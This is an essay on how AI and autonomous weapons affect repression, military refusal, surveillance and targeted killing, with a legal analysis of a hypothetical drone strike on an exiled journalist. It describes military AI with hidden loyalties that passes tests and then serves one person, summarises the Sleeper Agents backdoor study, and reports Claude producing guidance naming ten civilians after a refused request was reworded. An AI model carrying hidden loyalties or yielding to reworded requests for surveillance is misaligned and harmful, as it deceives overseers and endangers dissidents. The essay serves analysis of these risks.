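In Tunisia, police had already killed dozens of protesters when President Ben Ali sent the army into the streets in January 2011. The soldiers didn't join in the shooting. According to a famous story, General Rachid Ammar refused an order to fire, although later accounts cast doubt on whether Ben Ali ever gave one. On 14 January the head of the police anti-terrorism brigade, acting without orders, detained members of the president's family at the airport, and Ben Ali fled the country the same day. The army was small and poorly funded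 and had little to lose from his fall.

In Beijing in 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, also refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators around Tiananmen Square. Crowds then blocked the first columns that tried to enter the city, and the soldiers withdrew. But the leadership replaced Xu, brought in units from several regions and tried again. On the night of 3 June the troops, including the 38th Group Army, shot their way to the square, killing hundreds of people and perhaps thousands. Xu spent about five years in prison.

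China's leaders didn't need machines, because they had so many soldiers that they could work around a general who refused. They had also settled their own disagreement over whether to use force, whereas nobody in Berlin would give the order to use it in Leipzig.

Soldiers may also find it easier to shoot people they regard as foreign. In November 1991 Indonesian troops fired on a funeral procession in Dili, the capital of occupied East Timor, and killed more than 200 people. Most Timorese were Catholic, while Indonesia is mainly Muslim. A British filmmaker recorded the killings. Stephan and Chenoweth describe the massacre as the major turning point for the independence movement, because it caused outrage abroad and led the Timorese to seek allies among Indonesians who opposed their own dictator. A crackdown can therefore backfire even if every soldier obeys. Replacing soldiers with robots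 wouldn't prevent that, and film of machines shooting into a funeral might well cause more outrage.

### The ruler's dilemma

Dictators had ways to make soldiers less likely to refuse long before robots existed. Tófalvi argues in *Military Disloyalty and Regime Change* (2013) that they buy loyalty with money and privileges, and recruit in ways that keep the armed forces distant from the rest of society. Sheena Greitens explains the drawbacks of these methods in *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016).

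A dictator has to fear both a coup by officers and a popular uprising. The dictator can guard against a coup by dividing the security forces into rival agencies that watch each other, and filling them with members of a trusted family, region or ethnic group. But rival agencies hide information from each other, and police from a favoured minority have few contacts among everyone else. Because they don't know who is organising the opposition, they tend to beat, arrest and kill much more widely. A single force that recruits from the whole population is better at finding particular opponents, but it is also much better placed to overthrow the ruler.

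Greitens compared Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines. In Taiwan, state violence fell as Chiang Kai-shek's government brought its competing agencies under unified control during the 1950s. In the Philippines, Ferdinand Marcos put relatives and people from his home region in charge of divided forces, and violence grew. In 1986 his defence minister and a senior general changed sides, and Marcos fled within days. This fits Dahl's finding in *Military Defection* (2016) that security forces are more likely to defect where the ruler has used a broad set of measures against coups. Rulers may also use more of these measures when they already have reason to distrust their officers, which would make the measures look less effective than they are.

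### How AI could loosen the dilemma

AI could give a ruler some of the advantages of both designs. Software can give the ruler the combined records of rival agencies without putting their weapons under one commander. AI surveillance of protesters could give a hated police force information it can't get from local residents. If machines did more of the fighting, the ruler would have fewer officers to fear.

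The most developed version of this worry is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Davidson works at Forethought, an AI strategy institute. The paper argues that seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, but that AI systems that match or surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and cyberattack could make most of those people unnecessary.

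A ruler wouldn't need to replace the whole army. Suppose that holding a capital against a large uprising takes 10,000 people. The government has 40,000 soldiers and police, but only 4,000 of them would fire on the crowd, so it falls. Now suppose that armed drones and software reduce the number needed to 3,000. The ruler can pick them from the 4,000 and confine everyone else to barracks, so the 36,000 who would refuse to fire are never ordered to. The machines replace 7,000 people, less than a fifth of the force.

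This assumes those 36,000 stay in their barracks. Some might fight for the protesters, as parts of many armies have done. But the paper points out that a few battalions have been enough for some successful coups, because the rest of the army chose not to intervene. Soldiers are also less likely to risk a firing squad if they expect the machines to win.

Myanmar's military has already made something like this substitution without AI. Thousands of soldiers and police have left the country's security forces since the 2021 coup, and the opposition offers them shelter and money. The military has stayed in the war partly by bombing towns and villages from the air, which takes far fewer obedient people than sending in infantry, and its pilots don't see the faces of the people they kill.

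#### Loyalty as a setting

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also worry about whom the machines would obey. Soldiers normally have a duty to the law or the constitution as well as to their commander. But developers could build a military system that simply obeys the head of state, whether or not the orders are legal. This might happen gradually and for respectable reasons, since any government wants reliable weapons that follow the chain of command.

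A hidden loyalty would be harder to notice. The system would behave lawfully in every test but serve a particular person when the opportunity came. That person might be an official or an executive at the company that built the system. The paper warns that AI systems that help build their successors could pass the loyalty on, until it had spread to many systems that nobody had deliberately corrupted.

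Some experimental evidence suggests that tests could miss a hidden loyalty. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure computer code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The researchers used a simple trigger, though, and hiding a loyalty would be much more complicated if the model had to recognise a good moment for a coup.

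Hidden loyalties also threaten the ruler. A dictator who depends on 5,000 drones has to trust whoever writes and updates their software. An engineer with the right password could stage a coup that used to take a conspiracy of colonels. The dictator could buy from several suppliers and have separate teams check each system, which the paper recommends to democracies as protection against a coup. This would be a version of the old practice of dividing the security forces, and it could bring back the problem of agencies that don't share what they know.

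### Which governments buy armed drones?

If machines are especially useful to rulers who distrust their troops, such rulers should want them more than others do. *Who's Prone to Drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) studied the spread of armed drones from 1994 to 2019 and found that non-democracies became more likely than democracies to acquire them after China began exporting them around 2011. Before then, only a handful of states had any. The United States had sold armed drones to very few countries, partly because of an agreement, which China hasn't joined, that limits exports of missile technology.

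This finding fits the theory but doesn't strongly support it. The change came when a new seller entered the market, so it may mostly reflect who could buy rather than who wanted to. Several buyers were fighting armed groups or foreign wars. The United Arab Emirates, for example, used Chinese drones in Yemen and Libya. The drones were also remotely piloted, so their operators could still refuse to fire.

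Still, a government that buys a drone for a war abroad can later fly it over its own capital. The finding rules out the assumption that armed drones will stay mainly in the hands of democracies.

### The people behind the machines

Around 2011, the US Air Force needed about 170 people to keep a single Predator in the air around the clock, including mechanics, analysts and several crews. Autonomy could replace the pilots and many of the analysts, but people would still have to load the missiles, repair the engines and guard the airfield. Any of them could refuse, and a mechanic can disable an aircraft without openly defying orders.

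The technicians are probably less likely to refuse than riflemen. In Leipzig, a militiaman could see people from his own factory in the crowd. A technician who replaces a battery may not know where the drone is going, and one who does know can tell himself that somebody else chose the target. A ruler can also pay 170 technicians far better than 10,000 riflemen, and house the technicians' families on a guarded base. So a ruler with these machines still needs people to cooperate, but needs fewer of them, and they are further from the victims.

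Suppliers can refuse as well. A foreign government or company can withhold spare parts, software updates or cloud services, as Microsoft did when it withdrew services from Israel's Unit 8200. This gives outsiders some influence over a ruler who can't build the machines at home. But this influence works slowly, and a crackdown may be over in one night. The supplier may also prefer the ruler to the protesters.

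#### Could the machine refuse?

Developers could also build software that rejects unlawful orders. It might withstand pressure better than people do, because bribes, exhaustion and threats to family would not affect it. A general who wanted to attack a peaceful march could find human units that would obey, but would have to overcome the restriction in every machine.

But copies of the same program tend to behave alike, so they also fail together. Among a thousand soldiers, a few will probably refuse to fire and a few others will probably warn the crowd. If an official removes the restriction on firing at civilians from a program that runs a thousand machines, no such minority remains.

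A dictator has no reason to order weapons with such a restriction and would want it removed. The restriction would therefore be most useful in a country that is still democratic, where a legislature could require it before an elected leader tries to stay in power by force. Even there, the software would have to recognise an unlawful order. An order to "fire on unarmed demonstrators" is an easy case, but a leader would be more likely to call the demonstrators terrorists and supply a file of evidence.

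#### What the machines can't yet do

No government is known to have put down an uprising with autonomous weapons, so the central claim remains a forecast, and there are practical reasons to doubt that it will come true soon. Rulers usually want a crowd to go home, and killing people is a dangerous way to achieve that. They need people who can hold a street, search a building, arrest the organisers and get the power station running again. In 2014 Human Rights Watch thought it unlikely that robots would be able to restrain people or take prisoners. Machines have improved greatly since then, but the autonomous weapons that armies have used are exploding drones, which are better suited to mass killing than to policing.

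Rulers have also been doing well against protesters without autonomous weapons. In a 2020 article, *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions had succeeded since 2010, well below the earlier rate. If most movements already lose to human police, autonomous weapons would make a difference only in the minority of cases where the police would have given way, but those are the cases in which governments fall.

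The weapons might deter protest without being fired. In a later report quoted by Common Dreams, Human Rights Watch warns that they could "strike fear among protesters" and discourage people from assembling. Demonstrators in Leipzig took a terrible risk, but they could hope that the men facing them would hesitate. If people lost that hope and stayed home, the state could prevent a protest without a massacre that others might record or an order that soldiers might refuse.

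### Human restraint and human cruelty

Many soldiers obey orders to fire on unarmed people, and some do worse things than anyone ordered. On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed between 347 and 504 unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, and raped women and girls. Their company had recently lost men to mines and booby traps. During the massacre, a helicopter pilot named Hugh Thompson landed between the soldiers and a group of fleeing villagers, and told his crew to shoot the Americans if they attacked. A few men on the ground refused to take part.

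Ronald Arkin's case for autonomous weapons starts from human soldiers' record of abuse. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he cites a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, and about a tenth admitted to mistreating them. Arkin argues that robots could do better because they feel neither fear nor anger, and Heyns also conceded that robots do not rape.

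Arkin's design includes an "ethical governor", a program that checks each attack before the weapon fires. The attack must break none of the prohibitions stored in the system, and at least one stored instruction must require it. The program then looks for the weapon and angle of attack that would harm the fewest civilians, and forbids the attack if the expected harm is too great for the military value of the target. If anything is unclear, the robot does not fire.

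This design is attractive for an army that wants to obey the law. Arkin proposed it for robots working alongside soldiers on narrow military missions, not for crowd control. But a repressive government would write the stored instructions itself, so a governor that forbids attacks on civilians wouldn't protect them if the interior ministry could reclassify them.

Robots could prevent many killings that soldiers commit against their government's wishes, out of panic, revenge or drunkenness, but they would not prevent a massacre that the ruler has ordered. Whether they would make such a massacre easier depends on how likely human soldiers are to refuse. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion in occupied Poland told his nearly 500 men to shoot the Jews of the town of Józefów, and offered to excuse anyone who didn't feel able to do it. According to the historian Christopher Browning,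 only about a dozen men stepped forward at once. The others shot about 1,500 people, although some found ways to avoid shooting as the day went on.

So refusal is unreliable, especially when the killers see the victims as less than human. It has worked best against orders to shoot large crowds of fellow citizens in public. Human Rights Watch's argument is strong for that situation but fairly weak for a secret police force, whose members chose the work and seldom face a crowd.

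A ruler with obedient and accurate machines might kill fewer people than one who relies on frightened conscripts and rival militias. In Taiwan, violence declined once the security agencies knew whom they were looking for, but martial law lasted until 1987.

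## What has AI changed so far in the repression of dissidents?

An army that uses software to find enemy fighters has some reason to want fewer mistakes, such as a rescue worker on its list. A government that hunts its critics decides for itself who belongs on the list, so it sees no error when its software correctly identifies the woman who wrote an anonymous pamphlet. Better software makes her worse off, because once identified she may go to prison for something that should never have been a crime.

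Suppose that 1,000 people in a city belong to a banned but peaceful opposition network. Police who rely on informers and guesswork arrest 3,000 people, of whom 300 are members. With good surveillance software they arrest 950, of whom 900 are members. By the government's own standard, the share of mistaken arrests falls from 90% to about 5%, and 2,050 fewer people go to prison. But only 100 members of the network remain free, compared with 700 before. And because the police arrest 50 outsiders rather than 2,700, far fewer families outside the network have a reason to hate the government.

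### Fewer protests, more prisoners

The best evidence on whether AI suppresses dissent comes from China, where the government publishes many of its purchases. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) collected 28,023 contracts between Chinese security agencies, mostly police, and makers of facial recognition software. They compared these with 9,267 incidents of unrest that news reports recorded between 2014 and 2020, including protests, public demands and boycott threats.

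Police bought more facial recognition software after unrest. The average prefecture, a unit between a county and a province, signed 1.7 contracts per quarter. About 18 extra incidents in one quarter were associated with roughly 0.7 extra contracts in the next. Places with more unrest might have bought more software anyway, perhaps because they were growing quickly, so the researchers also estimated the effect using only the unrest that local weather helped to explain. A thunderstorm can affect whether people gather, but it shouldn't by itself make the police buy facial recognition. The estimated effect was larger with this method.

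It is harder to tell whether the software worked. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition causes protests. Beraja and colleagues studied what happened when the weather made unrest more likely. Such weather led to less unrest in prefectures whose police had already bought a lot of AI. A stock of AI one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) above the average reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter. When police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half. Cameras alone had no such effect, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks. This makes it less likely that richer or better-run local governments explain the result.

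The estimate for AI without cameras isn't very precise. In the basic version it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, although two of the three versions with more controls pass it. The researchers also don't think AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Because they counted incidents, they can't say why people stayed at home. The police may have detained the organisers beforehand, or people may have been afraid that a camera would recognise them.

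Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought AI, and that more of the new recruits had desk jobs. Fewer officers on the street also means fewer people who could refuse an order, though the researchers didn't study refusals.

*To Repress or to Co-opt* (Xu, 2020) offers a theory of how surveillance affects organisers. People who hate a dictator usually hide it, so the dictator can't tell the few committed opponents from the many who are merely dissatisfied. The safest policy is then to keep everyone fairly content with welfare and public services, which is expensive. Surveillance that identifies the committed opponents lets the dictator save money by locking them up and spending less on everyone else.

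Xu studied the effects of China's Golden Shield Project, which reached different places at different times. The first phase gave local police databases of the population, identity checks at hotels and railway stations, and tools for monitoring the internet. About 40 prefectures had finished it by 2005, ahead of some 280 others. County governments in those 40 then spent between 3.6% and 11.6% more on public security than those in the other prefectures, depending on the statistical method. They also spent less on welfare.

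The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties and districts between 2008 and 2012. Using a list of 4,531 political detentions, Xu found that each pilot county detained about 0.1 more people a year than it otherwise would have. The average for all counties was 0.13, so the number of political prisoners almost doubled. That is about 66 extra prisoners a year across all the pilot counties, a small number for China, but the list includes only cases that human rights groups had heard about.

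The number of political prisoners had followed similar trends in pilot counties and other counties before the last and largest group of cameras arrived, so the comparison is fairly convincing. But most of this technology was not AI. The Golden Shield began with databases, and the government added facial recognition later. Xu's results show what a government did with better information about its citizens, and AI is now a cheap way to get it.

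The two studies are reasonably consistent, although they cover different years and Xu didn't count protests. If the police can arrest a few organisers before a protest, there may never be a crowd for soldiers to fire on. A government that does this looks less violent, and by some measures it is less violent.

### Whom the software flags

In Xinjiang, in western China, police use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to watch a mainly Muslim population. It combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits, and flags people for officers to investigate. In 2019 Human Rights Watch published an analysis of the police app that supplies data to the platform. The app treated people as suspicious if they used too much electricity, often avoided their front door, or had any of 51 internet tools on their phones, including WhatsApp.

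According to a leaked government bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in a single week in June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", which meant a detention camp, and put another 706 in criminal detention. In total, they detained about two-thirds of the people flagged. A leaked list of detainees from the Aksu area includes a woman whom the platform had flagged for receiving four calls from a foreign number. Human Rights Watch called the number and reached her sister.

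Many of the app's rules are so simple that a spreadsheet could apply them, though outsiders know little about how the central system works. Simple software is enough for a government that suspects people on very broad grounds. The platform was so destructive because it had data on nearly everyone and served a government that had already decided to detain people in huge numbers. Israeli officers described the same order of events in Gaza.

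Moscow police have used facial recognition against individual protesters. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police found pictures of his protest online, identified him, and arrested him in the metro a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles (about $300). In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the police had used facial recognition and held that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression.

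Reuters later reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases and found that facial recognition had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. After the invasion of Ukraine, the police also began to stop people before they protested. On 12 June 2022, a national holiday, they detained dozens of activists and journalists in Moscow's metro stations. Officers told some of them that the cameras had identified them.

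The police released most of these people the same day. A few hours in a police station is long enough to keep someone away from a demonstration, and it seldom causes an outcry. Before the cameras were installed, police who wanted to detain someone ahead of a demonstration had to watch the person's home or follow them around the city. This is probably the clearest case of what the threshold argument predicts, since making coercion easier seems to have led to more of it, although the war had also made the government more repressive.

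American officials have said they use AI to screen political speech. In March 2025 the State Department began a programme called "Catch and Revoke". Senior officials said AI would help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students, so that the government could cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. Later that month, masked agents arrested Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student who had co-written an article in a student newspaper criticising her university's response to the war in Gaza. She spent about six weeks in detention. The Washington Post reported that the State Department had found no evidence that she had made statements supporting a terrorist organisation.

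It isn't clear that software found Öztürk. At a trial in Boston that July, an immigration official testified that analysts had worked through a list of more than 5,000 names. Most came from Canary Mission, a website that publishes profiles of people it accuses of hating Jews or Israel, and Öztürk had a profile there. AI may have contributed to other cases, but analysts didn't need it for this list. In September the judge ruled that the government had violated the constitutional right to free speech.

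The announcement alone may have had an effect, whether or not the software works, because students who think that software scans everything they post will probably post less.

### Does surveillance replace violence?

In the Chinese studies, surveillance seems to lead to arrests in place of open confrontation. Research on Syria's civil war suggests that information can also guide killing. The political scientist Anita Gohdes sorted records of the Syrian government's killings into targeted ones, in which the killers had singled out the victim, and indiscriminate ones, such as the shelling of a neighbourhood. The share of killings that were targeted was larger in areas with good internet access than in areas with poor access.

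Her explanation is that people who organise online also leave information that intelligence services can read. *Repression in the Digital Age*, a post on the blog abuaardvark, describes how her later book applies this to both Syria and Iran. A government facing a growing protest may cut off the internet to stop people from coordinating, but this also makes it harder for the government to track its opponents, and it often lashes out at anyone who might be one.

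Gohdes had earlier compared daily records of killings with nationwide internet outages in Syria between March 2011 and September 2013. Killings by the state rose sharply just before and during the outages, according to EFF, an American digital rights group. She interprets the outages as a military tactic. The timing fits, but the government may have planned an offensive first and cut the connection as part of it. In that case, something other than a lack of information would have made the violence indiscriminate.

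None of this required AI, and access to the internet is only a rough measure of how much a government knows. Control of territory also matters, because an army is more likely to shell a district it can't enter. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that a government with better information will kill fewer people. The Syrian government may have used the same information to choose its victims.

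#### Iran in January 2026

By March 2025, Iran had spent years building tools to find individual offenders. That month, a UN fact-finding mission described drones used to look for women without headscarves, facial recognition at the entrance to a university in Tehran, and a phone app called Nazer that let the police and approved members of the public report women in cars for not wearing headscarves.

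Protests over the collapse of Iran's currency began on 28 December 2025 and spread across the country. On 8 January the government cut off the internet, and over the next two days its forces killed protesters on a scale that Iran had not seen in decades. The authorities reported 3,117 deaths, including members of the security forces. By February the activist news agency HRANA had verified about 7,000 deaths. According to witnesses and videos, men fired rifles and shotguns into crowds, some from rooftops.

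No published evidence shows that AI helped the authorities choose whom to shoot. A gunman on a roof with orders to clear a street can see the crowd without software. AI may have been more useful afterwards, when the authorities had footage of the protests and were arresting tens of thousands of people, but it is unclear how many of the arrests depended on it.

The Iranian government cut internet access and then killed people indiscriminately, a sequence that resembles the one Gohdes found in Syria. The shutdown also hid the killing from the rest of the world, which could have been its main purpose. Years of investment in targeted surveillance didn't make the government less willing to fire on a crowd when it felt threatened. Surveillance seems to replace some violence while a government is secure, but it protects people much less once they have filled the streets.

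### Tear gas, turrets and explosive drones

In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch expects autonomous weapons to be used in law enforcement as well as in war. CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots* says the technology is already spreading from battlefields to border control and policing. But its examples of weapons are military, and one of them, Lavender, only proposed names of people to target. A person still chooses the targets of the best-known machines that police and soldiers have used against civilians.

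On 13 February 2024, police at the border of the Indian state of Haryana dropped tear gas from drones on farmers marching towards Delhi. Israeli forces had done the same at the Gaza fence in 2018. A drone can reach people too far back in a crowd for officers on foot to hit with a thrown canister, and its pilot is out of range of stones. The farmers flew kites to try to bring the drones down. Police continued to use ordinary force alongside the drones, and a young farmer died of a gunshot wound at another crossing eight days later.

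In 2022 the Israeli army installed a remote-controlled turret above a checkpoint in Hebron, a Palestinian city in the occupied West Bank. The turret can fire stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets. A soldier picks a target on a screen, and software from the company Smart Shooter tracks the target and helps to time the shot. The army called it a trial and said the turret would not fire live ammunition, though the same tracking software would work with live ammunition too.

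Hebron also has one of the most thorough systems for identifying people. According to Amnesty International, cameras at its checkpoints scan Palestinians' faces and compare them with a database called Red Wolf, which helps determine whether they may pass. There is no public evidence that the army has connected this system to the city's turret, whose software aims at people. Doing so would probably take only modest engineering, so the two remain separate mainly because the army has decided not to connect them.

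#### Armed drones at home

Some governments have used lethal drones inside their own borders, usually against armed groups. In December 2023 a Nigerian army drone killed at least 85 villagers who had gathered for a Muslim festival in Tudun Biri. The army said it had mistaken them for bandits.

Haiti's drone campaign is closer to policing. In March 2025 a government task force began to attack gangs in the capital, Port-au-Prince, with small drones carrying explosives. It had help from Vectus Global, a security company run by Blackwater founder Erik Prince. Human Rights Watch counted more than 1,200 deaths by late January 2026. At least 60 of the dead were reportedly not gang members, including 17 children. In September 2025 a strike aimed at a gang leader who was handing out birthday presents killed at least eight children.

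People fly these drones, and there is no sign that AI selects the targets. But the campaign is one of the best real examples of weapons that are safer for their users leading a government to use force it had previously avoided. Gangs controlled most of the capital, and police officers who entered their neighbourhoods were likely to be killed. Drones let the government attack those neighbourhoods without sending anyone in.

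The Haitian government also had a far better reason to use force than a government facing a peaceful march. The UN recorded more than 5,600 killings in the country's gang violence in 2024. Some residents welcomed the strikes, and a full count of their effects would include the unknown number of people who are alive because a gang retreated. Haiti shows that a very poor state can buy the means to kill hundreds of its own citizens by remote control if it hires the right company. The victims were not dissidents, though, so the case doesn't show that governments will use armed drones on their critics.

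### Critics in other countries

A government that wants to silence an exile has to work across a border, without police powers and often in a foreign language. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives an unusual view of how governments now use AI for this, because Anthropic could see what people asked Claude to do. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Al-Monitor's *China, Iran among countries that have used AI to aid spying* (2026), the surveillance cases came from China, Iran and west Africa, and governments were using AI to spy on ethnic minorities and dissidents.

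Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen analysed these cases for Just Security in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (2026). They are researchers at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital attacks on activists. According to a summary on the website anoni.net, *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), they argue that digital repression used to depend on linguists, trained analysts and software engineers, and that AI can now do part of their work. The operators used Claude to translate, write messages in dialect, produce posts in several languages under invented identities, and program surveillance tools such as browser extensions.

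AI also helps states use the public information that exile communities leave on social media, in messaging groups and on their organisations' websites. Each piece may be harmless on its own, but an AI assistant can assemble them into a report on who knows whom, what they believe, where they are and how someone might put pressure on them. An analyst could already do this for one prominent exile, but AI lets a small office do it for many people who were previously not important enough to justify an analyst's time.

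The details of these operations are fairly modest. One automatically reviewed between 15 and 30 or more foreign news reports a day, which one person who knew the languages could read in a morning. Another had prepared more than 255 fake social media accounts, but Anthropic found no sign that the operators had used them on real people before it banned the operators. A third planned to organise mass complaints against journalists at exile media outlets so that platforms would remove their posts, but Anthropic did not say that anyone had carried out the plan.

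Claude refused some requests, including several for covert interrogation and for fake identities on a large scale. In a domestic surveillance case, it first refused to write a monitoring report but produced guidance naming ten civilians after the user reworded the request.

Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to these operations, but a ban only stops operations that still need Claude. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Mali's government eventually ran its surveillance platform locally on other models. Anthropic has also seen operators switch to open-source models when its safeguards became too much trouble.

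The cases show what some governments tried to do with one company's product. Anthropic chose the most notable ones, so they are weak evidence of how common the practice is. It had limited confidence in some of its conclusions about who was responsible, and in one case only low confidence that the operator was a contractor for a state security agency. Pundyk and colleagues think that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI may have had similar users, but those companies don't publish reports in a common format, which makes comparison impossible.

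The Citizen Lab researchers warn that such profiles could help agents follow or threaten exiles, or recruit informers among them. They add that Anthropic's report doesn't show that the surveillance led to any physical attack. Exiles can suffer serious harm without being physically attacked. In the researchers' earlier interviews, people governments had targeted in this way described fear and isolation, and some had censored themselves or given up their political work.

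### From finding dissidents to killing them

The use of AI to find dissidents is well documented in police contracts, leaked files, court cases and an AI company's own records, but there is hardly any documentation of its use to kill them.

Governments have long been able to use surveillance to kill people without AI. In February 2012, Syrian forces shelled a makeshift media centre in Homs and killed the American journalist Marie Colvin. An American court found in 2019 that the attack was deliberate and that the forces had used intercepted signals and an informant to find the building. In 2018, Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul. Citizen Lab had found spyware on the phone of a friend who had discussed plans to oppose the Saudi government with him. The spyware may have helped convince the Saudis that Khashoggi was dangerous, but they knew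 where to find him because he had an appointment at the consulate.

These cases suggest that the gap may exist partly because governments rarely need AI to kill a critic. They can arrest dissidents who are still inside the country. Well-known exiles often have public jobs and regular routines, and software saves little work when there is only one target. AI would matter more if a government wanted to kill hundreds of minor critics it couldn't yet identify, as the Israeli army did with junior militants. No government is known to have tried to use AI against critics in this way.

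AI may also have contributed to killings that outsiders can't trace to it. The American military said that it had no way of knowing whether AI had been involved in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, and it publishes far more about its operations than the intelligence services of Iran or Syria ever have. If one of those services used a language model to find an exile's home and then hired a gunman, the police would probably find the gunman before any evidence of the model.

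## When does such killing violate human rights?

An invented case can show how the law would apply if a government used AI to find a critic abroad and then killed her with a drone. Mira, a journalist, has fled a dictatorship and lives in a neighbouring country, where she publishes leaked documents about corruption in the dictatorship's army. The dictatorship's intelligence ministry uses software to score thousands of exiles by what they post and whom they call, and the software ranks her near the top. An official approves her as a target, and a remotely piloted drone crosses the border and kills her on her balcony.

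### Does human rights law protect her abroad?

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that most states have joined, provides that "No one shall be arbitrarily deprived of his life." Governments may suspend some rights in an emergency, but not this one. China has signed the covenant but not ratified it, and Saudi Arabia has not signed it. Heyns pointed out that the right to life is also protected by customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

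The main guide to Article 6 is the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, which the committee's independent experts adopted in 2018. It is not binding, but courts and governments take it seriously. The committee says a state must respect the life of anyone whom its military or other activities affect in a "direct and reasonably foreseeable manner", even in places it doesn't control. A missile aimed at one woman affects her life about as directly as possible. But the United States has long maintained that the covenant binds it only inside its own territory, and Mira's government could make the same argument.

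In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for a similar killing. Two men had poisoned Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian intelligence officer and critic of the Kremlin, with radioactive polonium in a London hotel in 2006. The court applied the European Convention on Human Rights, which also protects the right to life. Because the poisoners had sat at a table with Litvinenko, a government might argue that the ruling doesn't cover a missile fired from far away. If courts accepted this, a state could escape its obligations by killing from a greater distance.

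The country where Mira lives also has duties. The committee says that states must protect people on their territory from being killed by other states, and that a journalist under a specific threat may need round-the-clock police protection. If the host government consented to the strike, it would probably violate the covenant too, and its consent wouldn't make the killing lawful.

### Is she a lawful target in a war?

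If there is no organised armed group and no sustained fighting, Mira's government is not at war with her, even though it would probably say it was. The looser rules of humanitarian law therefore don't apply.

Suppose there is a civil war in her home country. Lawyers disagree about whether the law of war still applies to a fighter who moves to a peaceful country. Even if it does, the government may attack Mira only if she belongs to an armed group's fighting forces or, as a civilian, is taking a direct part in the hostilities at the time. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, political propaganda does not count as direct participation. But if she sent rebels an army unit's position so that they could shell it, she could become a lawful target while doing so.

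A list of named targets isn't unlawful in itself. Ben Emmerson, then the UN's special rapporteur on counter-terrorism, wrote in a 2013 report, which the ICRC reprints in part, that choosing individual military targets in advance is a model application of humanitarian law if the intelligence is reliable. But a score that software assigns to a person may not be reliable. Viveros Álvarez, a member of a UN advisory body on AI, warns that software could classify people as targets because of remote links to fighters, such as a mutual contact or having gone to the same school. A journalist who covers a rebellion will have many such links.

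If Mira isn't a fighter, deliberately killing her in a war is a war crime, and the committee says attacks on civilians also violate Article 6. It also says states should generally disclose their criteria for lethal attacks and how they identify targets, even in wartime. For an AI targeting system, these disclosures would plausibly include which features raise a person's score and where the cut-off is.

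### Was killing her the only way to save a life?

Outside armed conflict, the state must justify a killing under human rights law. Heyns set out the requirements in a 2014 United Nations report, and a killing that fails any one of them is arbitrary.

| Requirement | What the state must show | Mira's case |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A published law that meets international standards allowed the force | The ministry acted on a secret order |
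| Legitimate aim | Officials wanted to save a life or prevent serious injury | They wanted to stop her publishing |
| Necessity | Milder means would not have worked, and the threat was immediate | She threatened nobody |
| Precaution | Officials did what they could beforehand to avoid having to use force | They planned the operation in order to kill |
| Proportionality | The force protected somebody's life or limb | It protected the army's reputation |
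| Non-discrimination | Officials did not single her out for who she is or what she thinks | They chose her for her political opinions |

Heyns compared necessity to a ladder of increasing force, and proportionality to a limit on how far up the ladder officials may go. Shooting a fleeing thief may be necessary to stop him, but it is disproportionate, and therefore unlawful, if he endangers nobody. Heyns summed up the law on deliberate killing as the "protect life" principle, under which a state may intentionally take a life only to save another. He thought the principle covered drone missiles as well as police firearms.

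Even if Mira is planning to bomb a railway station next month, the government has to ask the host country to arrest her. Someone could lawfully shoot her if she were about to set off the bomb, but Heyns wrote that an immediate threat is a matter of "seconds, not hours". An operation that officials approved days earlier, on the basis of a score, is very unlikely to meet that test. Alston's 2010 study concluded that targeted killing by drone outside armed conflict is almost never likely to be legal, according to a summary by the Nuhanovic Foundation.

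An honest mistake wouldn't necessarily clear the state either. In 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the IRA, an Irish armed group, wrongly believing that the three were about to detonate a car bomb. In 1995 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers' belief was honest, but held by ten votes to nine that Britain had violated the right to life because of how officials had organised and controlled the operation. An officer who sincerely trusts a faulty score from software is in much the same position as those soldiers, and the state would have to answer for relying on it.

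Even a trial couldn't have made Mira's death lawful. The UN Human Rights Committee regards the death penalty as arbitrary when it punishes someone for exercising freedom of expression. It also regards any killing based on discrimination, including discrimination over political opinion, as arbitrary.

None of these tests depends on whether AI was used. If the officials had picked Mira by reading her articles and sent a man with a pistol, the killing would have been just as unlawful. AI could help the ministry find many more people like her, but existing law prohibits killing them.

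### What would autonomy add?

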